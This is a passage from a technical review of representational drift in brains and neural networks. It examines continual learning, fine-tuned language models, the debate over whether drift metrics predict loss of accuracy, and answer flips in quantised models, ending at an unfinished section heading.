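Drift may also come from learning that continues after performance has stopped improving. Small updates can then move the brain among many configurations that work equally well, as in the random walks that Braun and colleagues simulated in linear networks. Natrajan and Fitzgerald propose that this movement is directed towards configurations that have sparser activity and tolerate more disturbance of the synapses. Haimerl and Machens have shown that lasting changes in how easily neurons fire can produce drift even without changes in synapses.

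New learning could cause drift in two ways. It could change activity only along directions that the old task doesn't use, so nothing needs repair. Or it could slightly impair performance on the old task, and the brain could repair the damage without restoring the original activity. The review favours a mixture of turnover and this kind of repair, citing findings that drift in the hippocampus speeds up when animals revisit a place more often, and that drift slows with age, as turnover and plasticity do.

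The evidence conflicts on how new tasks affect drift. Pashakhanloo found that learning additional tasks can speed up drift in deep artificial networks, whereas Elyasaf and colleagues found that new environments slowed it in mice.

None of these causes explains by itself why RSA scores in the visual cortex stay near 0.4 instead of falling further. Yang and colleagues offer a possible explanation, using a simulated network whose inhibitory connections adjust to keep its activity steady. Single neurons' responses drifted in this network, but the relations among stimuli stayed within a limited range. When they randomly shuffled the adjustments, changes in those relations accumulated. The simulation shows that such self-regulation can limit drift, but not that it does so in mice.

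### Networks that learn one task after another

Artificial networks allow a cleaner test, since researchers can present exactly the same inputs to every checkpoint. *Learning continually with representational drift* formalises drift for a network in which each layer computes

$$h_l = h_{l-1}w_l+\epsilon,$$

where $h_l$ is the representation at layer $l$, $w_l$ is the layer's weights and $\epsilon$ is noise that comes and goes without accumulating. Drift occurs when a change in the weights alters $h_l$ while the input $x$ and the output $y$ stay the same. This is stricter than the paper's verbal definition, which requires only unchanged performance. The experiments below test the weaker condition.

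Networks that learn tasks in sequence usually forget the early ones, and the review predicts that only some methods of preventing this allow drift. Freezing parts of the network, or penalising changes to important weights, should suppress drift. Replay, which trains the network on stored examples from old tasks, should allow it, because the later layers can adjust when an earlier layer's representation of an old task changes. Restricting updates to directions that don't affect old tasks should also allow drift, as should training the new version to reproduce the old version's outputs.

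The review cites some earlier evidence for these predictions. Kao and colleagues found that representations stayed stable when they penalised weight changes but changed substantially with replay. Anthes and colleagues found drift under the other two approaches.

*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* compares several of these methods. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on 20 tasks in a row, each requiring it to distinguish five kinds of object in photographs. After every task, they compared the network's activations on the same held-out images from the first task. They trained ten networks from different random starts for each condition, but always compared checkpoints of the same network, so the units corresponded.

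The researchers also replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation to remove a possible artefact. Batch normalisation stores running averages of a layer's activations during training. These averages shift whenever the training images change, which would alter the activations for old images even if the network's weights stayed the same. Group normalisation avoids this by computing its averages separately for each image.

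Without protection against forgetting, the network learned each new task and quickly lost the old ones. A strong penalty on changes to important weights nearly froze the representations, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Training the network to reproduce its earlier outputs produced intermediate retention and drift. Replay, with 300 stored images per class, worked best. The network learned the later tasks and kept high accuracy on the first, although its representations drifted.

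Replay is the clearest case of drift with stable performance because the researchers tested the first task again after all the others. But the test was fairly easy, since the network received each image's task label and only had to choose among that task's five classes. Guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy. Stable accuracy on this test doesn't show that the network would still recognise the objects among all 100 classes.

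The amount of representational drift depends on the measure. Correlations between an image's old and new activations fell substantially, but CKA fell much less. The table gives the average scores under replay for this experiment and a second one with recurrent networks, which process an input over time.

| Network and layer | What the score compares | Checkpoints one task apart | Checkpoints furthest apart |
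|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, stages 2–4 | relations among images (CKA) | 0.87–0.97 | 0.68–0.80 |
| ResNet-18, stage 1 | relations among images (CKA) | about 0.64 | – |
| Recurrent network, hidden units | each unit's average activity over a trial (correlation) | – | 0.63 |
| Recurrent network, hidden units | activity of all units over a whole trial (correlation) | – | 0.59 |
| Recurrent network, hidden units | time course of each unit (correlation) | – | 0.43 |

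In stages 2 to 4, much of the movement thus preserved the relations among images, as a rotation would. But rotation can't explain all of the movement, because CKA was only 0.68 to 0.80. The researchers used the standard CKA formula rather than the debiased one, so these scores may understate how much the relations changed.

CKA and direct comparison of activations lead to opposite conclusions about which part of the network was most stable. By direct comparison, early stages changed more slowly than late ones, but stage 1, the earliest of the four, had the lowest CKA even after a single new task. This may be because all images produce a large common pattern of activity in stage 1, which would keep the old and new activations for any image similar. CKA removes this pattern by centring and compares only the remaining differences between images, which could have changed a good deal.

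The recurrent networks had 256 hidden units and learned 18 tasks adapted from experiments on animal cognition, such as reporting the direction of a stimulus after a delay. With replay, accuracy was at least 95 per cent for almost every combination of task and checkpoint. The exceptions came just after the network learned to respond away from a stimulus, which briefly disrupted tasks that require responding towards it. The evidence for stable behaviour is stronger here than the evidence about the kind of drift, because all the scores for this network compare activations unit by unit, and a rotation of the activations would lower them too.

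To test whether drift helps a network learn, the researchers added a penalty to replay that discouraged changes to the first task's representations in stages 3 and 4 of ResNet-18. Stronger penalties reduced drift without changing accuracy on the first task, but the network learned new tasks less well. Drift was therefore not necessary for remembering the first task. It may have helped the network learn new tasks, or the penalty may have prevented useful changes other than drift. The researchers don't decide between these explanations, and note that a better-designed penalty might suppress drift with less harm to new learning.

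### A language model fine-tuned in two ways

Language models offer fewer clear cases because fine-tuning usually aims to change what the model does, so behaviour can be stable only on tasks other than the one used for fine-tuning. In *DLLM-JEPA*, Nam (2026) reports such a case for LLaDA-8B, an eight-billion-parameter masked diffusion language model. This kind of model starts from hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, whereas most language models write text from left to right. It learns to do this by restoring tokens hidden in ordinary text.

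Nam fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using two methods. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model only to restore hidden tokens. The new method, DLLM-JEPA, added a second objective based on two versions of each text, one with few hidden tokens and one with many. The model has to use its representation of the first version to predict the representation that a slowly updated copy of itself gives to the second. In the configuration with the largest drift, the two versions had 10 and 90 per cent of their tokens hidden.

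To measure drift, Nam ran 100 Wikipedia passages through the base model and each fine-tuned copy, and averaged the hidden states over each passage's tokens. Drift at a layer was one minus the cosine similarity between the base model's average and the copy's. Drift was 3.60 times as large with DLLM-JEPA as with ordinary fine-tuning.

This ratio compares the drift of the two fine-tuned copies, so it doesn't show how far either moved from the base model. If ordinary fine-tuning had produced a drift of 0.01, DLLM-JEPA's would be 0.036, or angles of about 8 and 15 degrees. Ordinary fine-tuning plausibly produced little drift here, because the learning rate was about one seventh of that in Nam's more aggressive setting, where the ratio was 1.36. The ratio was 1.28 for Dream-7B, another diffusion model, and close to 1 when Nam fine-tuned LLaDA-8B to write regular expressions or Python code instead.

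The table shows the models' results in the configuration with the ratio of 3.60. The accuracies of the fine-tuned models are averages over three random seeds. The Wikipedia loss measures how badly a model restores hidden tokens in Wikipedia text, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in Wikipedia loss | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0 | 57.40% |
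| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.23% | −0.0004 | 57.93% |
| DLLM-JEPA | 67.07% | −0.0017 | 57.53% |

The claim of stable behaviour depends on the last two columns because the two copies differed on GSM8K itself. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and Nam used a fixed sample of 500 questions. The base model answered 287 of them correctly, and the DLLM-JEPA copies averaged 287.7.

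So small a test can rule out a collapse but not a modest decline. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error of a single model's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.574\times0.426}{500}}\approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because only questions that one model answers correctly and the other incorrectly affect the difference. Suppose there are 50 such questions. The standard error of the difference is then about $\sqrt{50}/500$, or 1.4 points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2.8 points in either direction. A true drop of five points would be very unlikely, but a drop of two would not. Using three seeds narrows the interval only partly, because all the models answered the same questions.

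Nam makes a similarly limited claim, presenting the MMLU result as a check against catastrophic forgetting, not as a comparison between the methods. The sample has only eight or nine questions per subject, so one changed answer moves a subject's score by more than 11 points. A serious loss in one subject could easily go unnoticed.

The Wikipedia loss matches the drift measurement better because both use the same kind of text. It barely changed, but the losses for the two fine-tuned copies come from one seed each, as does the ratio of 3.60. The drift measure is also limited because raw cosine is sensitive to rotation and to a constant offset. Nam checked that the representations hadn't collapsed into a few directions. Their effective dimension, by a measure similar to the participation ratio, was about 42 both before and after fine-tuning.

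Nam calls the pattern a dissociation between geometric and functional drift, but the two were still correlated. Across ten ordinary fine-tuning runs, those with more drift had larger increases in Wikipedia loss ($r=0.94$). The correlation across ten DLLM-JEPA runs was 0.75, which was not significantly different ($p=0.16$). The experiments show that a training objective can increase drift without a measurable loss on these tests, but they don't show that drift and forgetting are independent.

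### Fine-tuning that also changed predictions

Other studies compare a language model's layers before and after fine-tuning, but find that its behaviour also changed. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) introduce a method that trains only a few rows or columns of each weight matrix at a time. They first trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, for 100 steps to recognise paraphrases. They then fine-tuned it on six language tasks and compared the model before and after this fine-tuning, using linear CKA to compare each layer and KL divergence to compare the predictions.

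On the two paraphrase tasks, CKA remained high in the final layer and predictions changed little. On two less familiar tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and the grammar of sentences, CKA fell in the upper layers as the researchers trained more rows or columns at once. Predictions also moved further from their starting point, and accuracy improved.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the layers that change most also matter most for the task. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They measured change partly by the KL divergence between attention patterns (how each token distributes its attention over the others) before and after fine-tuning.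 This divergence was roughly 7 to 10 for Llama-3.2-1B, but no more than about 1 for Llama-2-7B.

The researchers also applied each model's output layer directly to its intermediate hidden states to test how well each layer could already produce the right answer. Fine-tuning improved these answers mostly in the later layers. Behaviour was not stable here either, because the models got better at their tasks.

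Li and colleagues looked for the components that mattered by estimating how much corrupting each connection inside the fine-tuned model would change the output. Keeping only the components on the 400 most important connections preserved at least 90 per cent of the original performance. These components were concentrated in certain layers, and their distribution was largely uncorrelated with where the changes were greatest.

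Much of the change may therefore have had little effect on the task, as one would expect if large drift can coexist with stable performance. But the method estimates how important a component is after fine-tuning, not how much its change contributed. An important component may need only a small adjustment to improve the output, and a large change elsewhere may still be necessary. Restoring a layer's original weights and measuring accuracy again could show whether that layer's change mattered.

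## Does the size of the drift predict a loss of performance?

If larger drift meant a larger loss of performance, engineers could monitor a model by comparing its activations on ordinary text, without labelled test questions. Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether this would work. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026), which is listed on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between drift and loss of accuracy, and recommends drift as an early warning. *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient* (Tonmoy, 2026), which is self-published, argues that similar amounts of drift can accompany anything from no loss to a severe one, depending on the training objective.

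### Adding noise to a model

Raju's main experiment used 26 sentence embedding models, which turn each sentence into a single vector. Raju added Gaussian noise at 51 levels and measured how far each noisy version had drifted from the clean one. To measure performance, Raju fitted a logistic-regression classifier to the embeddings and tested how well it separated positive from negative film reviews. The table gives averages over the 26 models for five of the noise levels. The first drift column is Raju's own measure, a form of RSA.

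| Noise level $\sigma$ | Accuracy lost (points) | Drift by Raju's measure | Drift by CKA | Drift by Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 5.4% | 3.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 23.2% |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 32.9% | 27.1% | 39.4% |
| 0.50 | 22.5 | 81.3% | 77.2% | 71.6% |

The rank correlation between drift and lost accuracy was 0.927 for Raju's measure, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. A second test, on 15 language models with up to seven billion parameters, gave 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903 respectively. According to the main text of *The Geometric Canary*, this test also included models with compressed weights or small low-rank weight changes. A list of models in the appendix is consistent with this, but another passage in the appendix gives the same correlations for noise alone.

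These correlations are high partly because of the design. Every column in the table rises with the noise, so any score that grows with $\sigma$, including $\sigma$ itself, would rank the conditions well. The experiment shows that noise damages both the geometry and performance on the task, but not that drift would reveal damage from another cause. Cross-validation trains the classifier on the noisy embeddings, so the accuracy figures measure how much information about sentiment survives in them, not whether an existing classifier would still work.

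### What the drift score is

Raju calls the measure Shesha, but the name covers two calculations. The original one describes a single representation matrix. It splits the units at random into two halves, $A$ and $B$, makes a table of the cosine distances between inputs from each half, and correlates the two tables by rank:

$$S(X)=\text{average over splits of }\rho_s\big(D_A(X),\,D_B(X)\big).$$

A high value means that either half of the units gives much the same picture of which inputs are close together. The drift experiments compare two versions instead, and use all the units of both:

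$$\text{drift}(X,Y)=1-\rho_s\big(D_X,\,D_Y\big).$$

This is one minus the RSA score for cosine distances. Raju's software package, Shesha, implements the two calculations as separate functions.

The distinction matters because of how *The Geometric Canary* explains its measure's advantage over CKA. It argues that CKA is unaffected by rotations and therefore misses a reorganisation that Shesha detects. This is true of the split-half score. Raju's other paper, *Geometric Stability*, gives an example in which a rotation lowers that score from 0.903 to nearly zero while CKA stays at 1. But a rotation doesn't change the cosine of the angle between any two inputs, so the drift score for the same rotation would be exactly zero. The revised version of *Geometric Stability* also states that rotation doesn't change full tables of cosine distances.

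Rotation therefore can't explain why the drift score exceeds CKA's. *The Geometric Canary* also mentions that the top principal components dominate CKA, which is a better explanation. A rank correlation counts every pair of inputs equally, so changes among many moderately distant inputs can affect it while barely affecting CKA. The two scores also differ because CKA requires centring and plain cosine distance doesn't.

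### Is a larger number more sensitive?

In a separate experiment, Raju compared 23 pairs of published language models from 11 families. Most pairs consisted of a base model and a copy trained further to follow instructions. Raju ran 200 short prompts through both models in each pair and averaged the final layer's activations over the tokens of each prompt. Average drift was 25.1 per cent by Raju's measure and 12.9 per cent by CKA. *The Geometric Canary* presents this difference as nearly double the sensitivity.

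The ratio between two scores on different scales doesn't measure sensitivity. Squaring every CKA score would leave the order of the 23 pairs unchanged, but it would raise CKA's average drift from about 13 to about 23 per cent and remove nearly all of the gap between the two scores. A score is useful for detection if it separates real changes from ordinary variation, and its average size doesn't show whether it does.

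The variation among families is more informative, because no single rescaling can explain it. The ratio was 1.1 for the BLOOM models but 5.2 for Llama. For Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned copy, Raju's measure gave 34.9 per cent and CKA gave 6.7. The two measures clearly detect different changes in these models. Raju didn't measure accuracy on any of the 23 pairs, so it is unknown which measure is more closely related to behaviour. If the results for noise carried over, an average drift of 25 per cent would mean a loss of three to five points, but instruction tuning may just as well have improved the models.

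One of the pairs compares two base models, Pythia-1B and a version trained on the same text with duplicates removed. The drift between them is 10.6 per cent, close to the 10.9 per cent between Qwen2-0.5B and its instruction-tuned copy. From these figures alone, a reader couldn't tell which model had been retrained and which had been instruction-tuned.

### Thresholds and false alarms

*The Geometric Canary* also claims that its measure gives earlier warning. With alarms set at 5 per cent drift, the alarm for Raju's measure went off at a lower noise level than the one for CKA in 19 of the 26 embedding models, and at the same level in the other seven. The average levels were close, at 0.123 for Raju's measure and 0.136 for CKA. This result, too, depends on how each measure is scaled. At a noise level of 0.10, Raju's measure averaged 5.4 per cent and CKA 3.9, so a CKA alarm set slightly below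 4 per cent would have gone off at about the same noise level as Raju's. The Procrustes alarm went off earliest, at 0.040, before the noise had reduced accuracy.

Raju counts such early alarms as false if accuracy has fallen by less than one point. For this test, Raju made low-rank changes to language models' weights, apparently at random rather than by training, since the paper describes the changes only by their rank and initial size. According to the paper's text, Procrustes raised false alarms in 44 per cent of the cases with almost no loss, against 7.3 per cent for both Raju's measure and CKA. The paper's figure gives 38.7 per cent for Procrustes and 6.5 per cent for Raju's measure, which corresponds to 48 and 8 of 124 cases. In both versions, the rate for Procrustes is roughly six times the rate for Raju's measure.

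Most of this difference would disappear if each measure had its own threshold. The area under the ROC curve summarises how well a score separates two groups over all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the low-rank changes, the area was 0.990 for Raju's measure, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. With both thresholds set to give 5 per cent false alarms, Raju's measure detected 90.2 per cent of the damaged cases, compared with 85.4 per cent for Procrustes.

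For models compressed to four bits per weight, *The Geometric Canary* gives an average drift of 3.6 per cent in its main text, which is below the alarm threshold, but 6.2 per cent in its appendix, which is above it. The paper reports little functional damage from compression, so if the higher figure is correct, the average four-bit model would trigger a false alarm. The alarm would be false only as a warning about accuracy, since the representations did change.

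### Changing the objective

Tonmoy tested whether the cause of the drift matters. The main experiments used E5-base-v2, a text encoder for search engines. Its developers had trained it contrastively, so that a query lies close to passages that answer it and far from others. Tonmoy made changed copies of the model in six ways:

- Two copies had further contrastive training on MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries and passages. One of them used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. In the other, all the weights could change.
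- Two copies had LoRA training in which the model predicts hidden words, known as masked-language modelling. One used Wikipedia and the other the MS MARCO passages.
- One copy had Gaussian noise added to its weights.
- One copy had a random low-rank change of the same size, layer by layer, as the contrastive LoRA update.

Tonmoy measured drift by linear CKA and by the overlap of each query's ten nearest neighbours. The performance measure was the quality of the first ten search results, scored from 0 to 100, on MS MARCO and NFCorpus, a medical collection. Results for the trained copies are averages over three random seeds.

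| Change to E5 | Neighbourhood overlap | CKA | MS MARCO (points) | NFCorpus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random low-rank change | 0.973 | 0.9998 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Contrastive, LoRA | 0.597 | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.570 | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Contrastive, all weights | 0.569 | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Hidden words, Wikipedia | 0.479 | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Hidden words, MS MARCO | 0.434 | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

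The copies trained on hidden words drifted further than the others by both measures and also lost the most performance, although Tonmoy describes the last five conditions as comparable in drift and very different in damage. Ranking all six conditions by overlap and by loss gives a rank correlation of 0.94 on each benchmark, as high as in *The Geometric Canary*. The table as a whole therefore supports a link between drift and loss.

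The cleanest comparison is between Gaussian noise and contrastive training of all the weights, which produced almost exactly the same overlap. On NFCorpus, noise lowered the score by 6.6 points, about four times the 1.6 points lost with training, although the trained copy was slightly further from the original by CKA. On MS MARCO the order was reversed, with losses of 1.3 points for noise and 2.8 for training, but both copies stayed within the original model's 95 per cent confidence interval. The random low-rank change hardly moved the representations but came with a gain of 3.4 points on NFCorpus, so differences of a few points there may be due to chance.

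Tonmoy defends the broader comparison with ratios. Among the contrastive LoRA copy, the noisy copy and the two hidden-word copies, the largest drift was at most 1.8 times the smallest, whichever texts were used to measure it, while the largest MS MARCO loss was 7.8 times the smallest. This is decisive only if losses normally grow in proportion to drift, and they needn't, even for a single kind of change. In Raju's experiment, increasing noise from 0.10 to 0.20 multiplied drift by about four and the loss of accuracy by seven. Loss didn't rise steeply enough with drift in that experiment to explain Tonmoy's figures, but it could in another model. A better test would stop the hidden-word training early, when overlap had fallen only to 0.57, and compare that checkpoint with the contrastive copy.

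The evidence that the training objective affects performance is stronger than the evidence that drift does not. Before running the experiment on MS MARCO passages, Tonmoy registered a prediction that hidden-word training would lower performance by at least 5 points if the objective was responsible, and by almost nothing if the unfamiliar Wikipedia text was. Performance fell by 10.2 points, compared with 2.1 points for contrastive training on the same passages. The objective therefore had a large effect on the loss, but it also changed the drift.

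### More drift, better results

Tonmoy repeated part of the experiment with BERT, an older language model trained to predict hidden words, not to search. Further hidden-word training caused relatively little drift, leaving an overlap of 0.836, and improved its NFCorpus score by 1.2 points. Contrastive training caused much more drift, with overlap falling to 0.321, but it also improved the score much more, by 16 points, from 7 to 23.

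Tonmoy had registered this experiment as another comparison at matched drift, which required an overlap between 0.28 and 0.36 after hidden-word training. The overlap was 0.836, which invalidated the test under the registered rules. That leaves an unplanned comparison between two versions with very different amounts of drift.

The result still answers part of the question, because it shows that you can't tell from the size of the drift whether a model got better or worse. The larger drift came with the larger change in performance, so the result doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The result is also unsurprising, because BERT was poor at search and contrastive training taught it a new skill, which required reorganising its representations.

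The intermediate checkpoints give another reason not to treat drift as a cumulative measure of what a model has learned. During hidden-word training, BERT's overlap with the original fell to 0.805 by the third pass through the data, then rose to 0.836 by the fiftieth. The NFCorpus score was 8.14 at both points.

### When the performance measure moves

The correlation between drift and performance also depends on how researchers measure performance. Tonmoy trained linear probes on unchanged E5 embeddings to sort bank customers' questions into the 77 categories of the Banking77 dataset. A probe trained on 2,000 examples with a fixed regularisation strength, which limits the size of its weights, got 63.5 per cent right. A probe trained on all 10,000 examples, with the strength chosen by cross-validation, got 92.05 per cent right. Both used the same embeddings, so the 28.5-point difference came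 entirely from how the probes were trained.

The weaker probe would also have been misleading about the effect of training. Its accuracy rose by 14.6 points during the contrastive fine-tuning, which suggests a clear improvement in the model, but the stronger probe's accuracy stayed at about 93 per cent throughout. Fine-tuning had apparently made the categories easier to learn from few examples without adding information about them. Raju's accuracy figures also come from logistic-regression probes, so part of the loss under noise may reflect how hard the classifier was to fit.

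### Random and directed changes

A simple calculation shows why noise and training can give different results. Suppose a fixed classifier scores a representation $x$ by the inner product $w\cdot x$, and the new version moves $x$ by $\delta$. The score then changes by

$$w\cdot\delta=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the movement and the direction that the classifier uses. Drift reflects the length of $\delta$, but the effect on the score also depends on $\theta$.

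If $\delta$ is random in a space of $d$ dimensions, $\cos\theta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions. It stays near that size however strong the noise is, so doubling the noise doubles the typical effect, and drift and damage rise together. Training, however, can move representations at right angles to $w$, which has no effect on the score at any distance, or directly along $w$, which has about 28 times the effect of random noise of the same length and can help or harm depending on the sign. Real networks are more complicated, because their later layers are nonlinear and may change too. But the calculation explains how Raju's correlations can be accurate for noise and still be a poor guide to training.

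The results by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt described earlier fit this account. Distance tracked accuracy much better when they deleted components from BERT than when they compared models that differed only in random seed. The two tests differ in other ways, though, since the seed comparisons measured accuracy on unusual inputs but similarity on ordinary ones.

Drift can be more informative when the kind of training stays the same. Tonmoy accepts that drift tracks the size of the effect as long as the objective's relation to the original training doesn't change. Drift and loss also rose together across Nam's ordinary fine-tuning runs. A threshold calibrated on past updates may therefore work for the next update of the same kind but fail when engineers switch to a new objective.

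A single correlation can mislead when it combines different kinds of change. The January 2026 version of *Geometric Stability* reported that the split-half score and similarity were unrelated over 2,463 configurations, with a correlation of about 0.01. The revised version no longer interprets the overall figure, because it combines transformations for which the correlation was 0.75 with others for which it was −0.47. A correlation between drift and lost accuracy likewise depends on which kinds of change are included.

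*Geometric Stability* also includes a training experiment in which representations drifted but accuracy barely changed. Raju trained image classifiers with different strengths of sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights that can be changed slightly without much harm to performance. Accuracy stayed between 94.9 and 95.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and between 77.0 and 78.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. CKA with the ordinary classifier fell to 0.925 on CIFAR-10 and 0.765 on CIFAR-100. But on CIFAR-100 the weakest setting had already lowered CKA to 0.772, and a twentyfold increase in strength lowered it only slightly more. Much of that drop may be the difference between any two training runs.

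*The Geometric Canary* also reports results on steering, which don't involve drift but support the same conclusion. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and Raju tried to predict how strongly it would affect a probe's accuracy. The split-half score, which uses no labels, correlated with the effect at 0.77 on artificial sentences but at only 0.10 on real film reviews. A score that compares the distances between inputs with their class labels reached 0.89 to 0.97. Most of the advantage came from the labels, since a standard measure of class separation, which also uses them, reached 0.89 to 0.95. On real text, then, geometry was informative about the task once the measurement included labels.

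### Similar representations, different answers

A small difference between representations doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared different language models, rather than versions of one model, on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The researchers computed linear CKA at the last token of each question between every pair of 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Average CKA was higher on questions that at most four models answered correctly (0.897) than on those that at least ten did (0.830).

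The researchers then divided the questions by whether the two models in a pair agreed. CKA was 0.906 where they gave the same answer and 0.951 where they gave different ones. It was highest, at 0.959, where both were wrong.

Differences between the groups of questions may explain part of this. For example, the bias of standard CKA depends on the number of questions, which varies with how often two models disagree. The hard and easy groups are similar in size (201 and 224 questions) but may contain different proportions of the four subjects. Comparing them within each subject removes that problem, and the results vary by subject. CKA was higher on hard questions by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, hardly differed for common sense, and was lower by 0.122 in mathematics.

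The same architectures had an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the architecture and the inputs rather than training.

The layer at which similarity is measured also matters. *Convergence Without Understanding* divides each model at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the answer will be correct. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The researchers conclude that the models encode questions similarly but reason differently, although the study compared activations and answers, not the steps of reasoning. For monitoring, a high score in the early layers is therefore weak evidence that two models will give the same answer.

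## What can unchanged accuracy hide?

Raju and Tonmoy both judged damage by an average score, but an average can stay the same while many of the answers behind it change. A test can also miss a change in behaviour if none of its questions involve that behaviour. A model whose activations drift while its accuracy holds may therefore have changed in ways its users would notice. Few researchers have measured both these hidden changes in behaviour and the changes in activations on the same models.

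### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose an old and a new version of a model each answer 1,700 of 2,000 questions correctly:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,620 | 80 | 1,700 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Total | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |

Both versions of the model answer 85 per cent of the 2,000 questions correctly, but 80 answers went from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right. Those 160 changes are 8 per cent of the questions. The versions may also give different wrong answers to some of the 220 questions that both get wrong, so they disagree on between 8 and 19 per cent of the questions in total. Someone who relied on the old version's correct answers would find nearly 5 per cent of them now wrong.

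Engineers had this problem before language models. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Milani Fard and colleagues studied prediction churn, the share of inputs on which a retrained classifier disagrees with its predecessor. Some churn is unavoidable because a model can't improve without changing some answers. But gains and losses that cancel out are unnecessary churn, and they make it harder to tell whether an update improved the model. All 160 flips in the example are unnecessary churn.

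Churn compares two particular models. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Marx, Calmon and Ustun instead considered all the models that fit the data about equally well. When such models give conflicting predictions for the same person, this is called predictive multiplicity. The researchers used data for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, and allowed a loss of one percentage point in accuracy. A single competing model could then change the predictions for 17 per cent of people, and 44 per cent would get a different prediction from at least one such model. These were linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, so predictions can conflict widely even when there are no representations to drift.

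### Flips in compressed language models

Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, and developers usually defend it by showing that accuracy hardly changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantisation schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the 16-bit original, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, which stores weights in 8 bits and keeps activations at 16, had almost no flips. Removing a model's last layers or pruning its weights also steadily increased flips while barely changing accuracy.

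The gains and losses balance even though, on a four-choice question, a right answer can become wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the margin between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for correct answers and 0.43 for incorrect ones, so noise from compression changes incorrect answers more easily. Under one 4-bit scheme, 5.0 per cent of the correct answers and 13.2 per cent of the incorrect ones changed.

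At 60 per cent accuracy, those rates would turn 3 per cent of all items from right to wrong. They would also change the answers to another 5.3 per cent that the model had got wrong. If two fifths of those new answers were correct, the model would regain 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy would then fall by less than a point, although more than 5 per cent of the items had switched between right and wrong.

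It is less certain that flips harm users. Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade responses on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. The original Llama-2-70B scored 7.4 out of ten, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.8 and 7.2. However, the copy with almost no flips also lost 0.2 points, roughly a third to a half of what the others lost, so part of the decline may come from noise in the grading or a lucky score for the original. Smaller models didn't decline consistently. The researchers describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, not as proof of damage.

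Later work found the same pattern in other models. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters that was 49.5 per cent accurate at 8 bits per weight and 49.8 per cent accurate at about six. But the two copies gave different answers to 15.8 per cent of questions, including cases where both were wrong. The 8-bit copy differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0 per cent of questions, which the paper treats as the noise floor.

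*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case that is harder to interpret. Vicuna-7B scored 0.52 on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, both before and after compression to six bits. The two versions were both right on only 29.4 per cent of the items, so about 45 per cent flipped from right to wrong or the reverse. Two models that guessed independently would each score about 0.5 and disagree on about half the items, so the original score was hardly evidence of ability.

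The comparison with the original model may also be unfair. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a science test fell from 0.81 to 0.64 at 8 bits and then stayed there down to 4 bits, which suggests that the researchers tested the original under different conditions. Their flip rate of 31.8 per cent for Mistral-7B is too high because it includes questions that both versions got wrong. The accuracies in the paper imply a rate of 15.4 per cent.

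Changes in output probabilities can give a good estimate of how many of a model's choices have changed. Felicio (2026, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals and counted how often the most probable next token changed. This rate was close to the average total variation distance per token, with a median ratio of 1.05 between the two. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

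KL divergence was a less reliable guide to how many token choices changed. A small disturbance shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to the disturbance's size, but KL grows with the square of that size. The share of token choices that change therefore grows roughly as the square root of KL. The constant of proportionality ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts, so a KL of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3 to 5.7 per cent of token choices had changed.

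These results come from outputs and don't show how far the activations moved. Rababah and colleagues did compare the models' attention weights, and found that their overall statistics stayed close to the original from 8 to 5 bits even though many answers had changed. An average drift score would probably be a poor guide to flips too. The same small movement can change an answer with a narrow margin and leave a confident one unchanged, so predicting flips would require each item's margin as well as its drift.

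### Outside the test set

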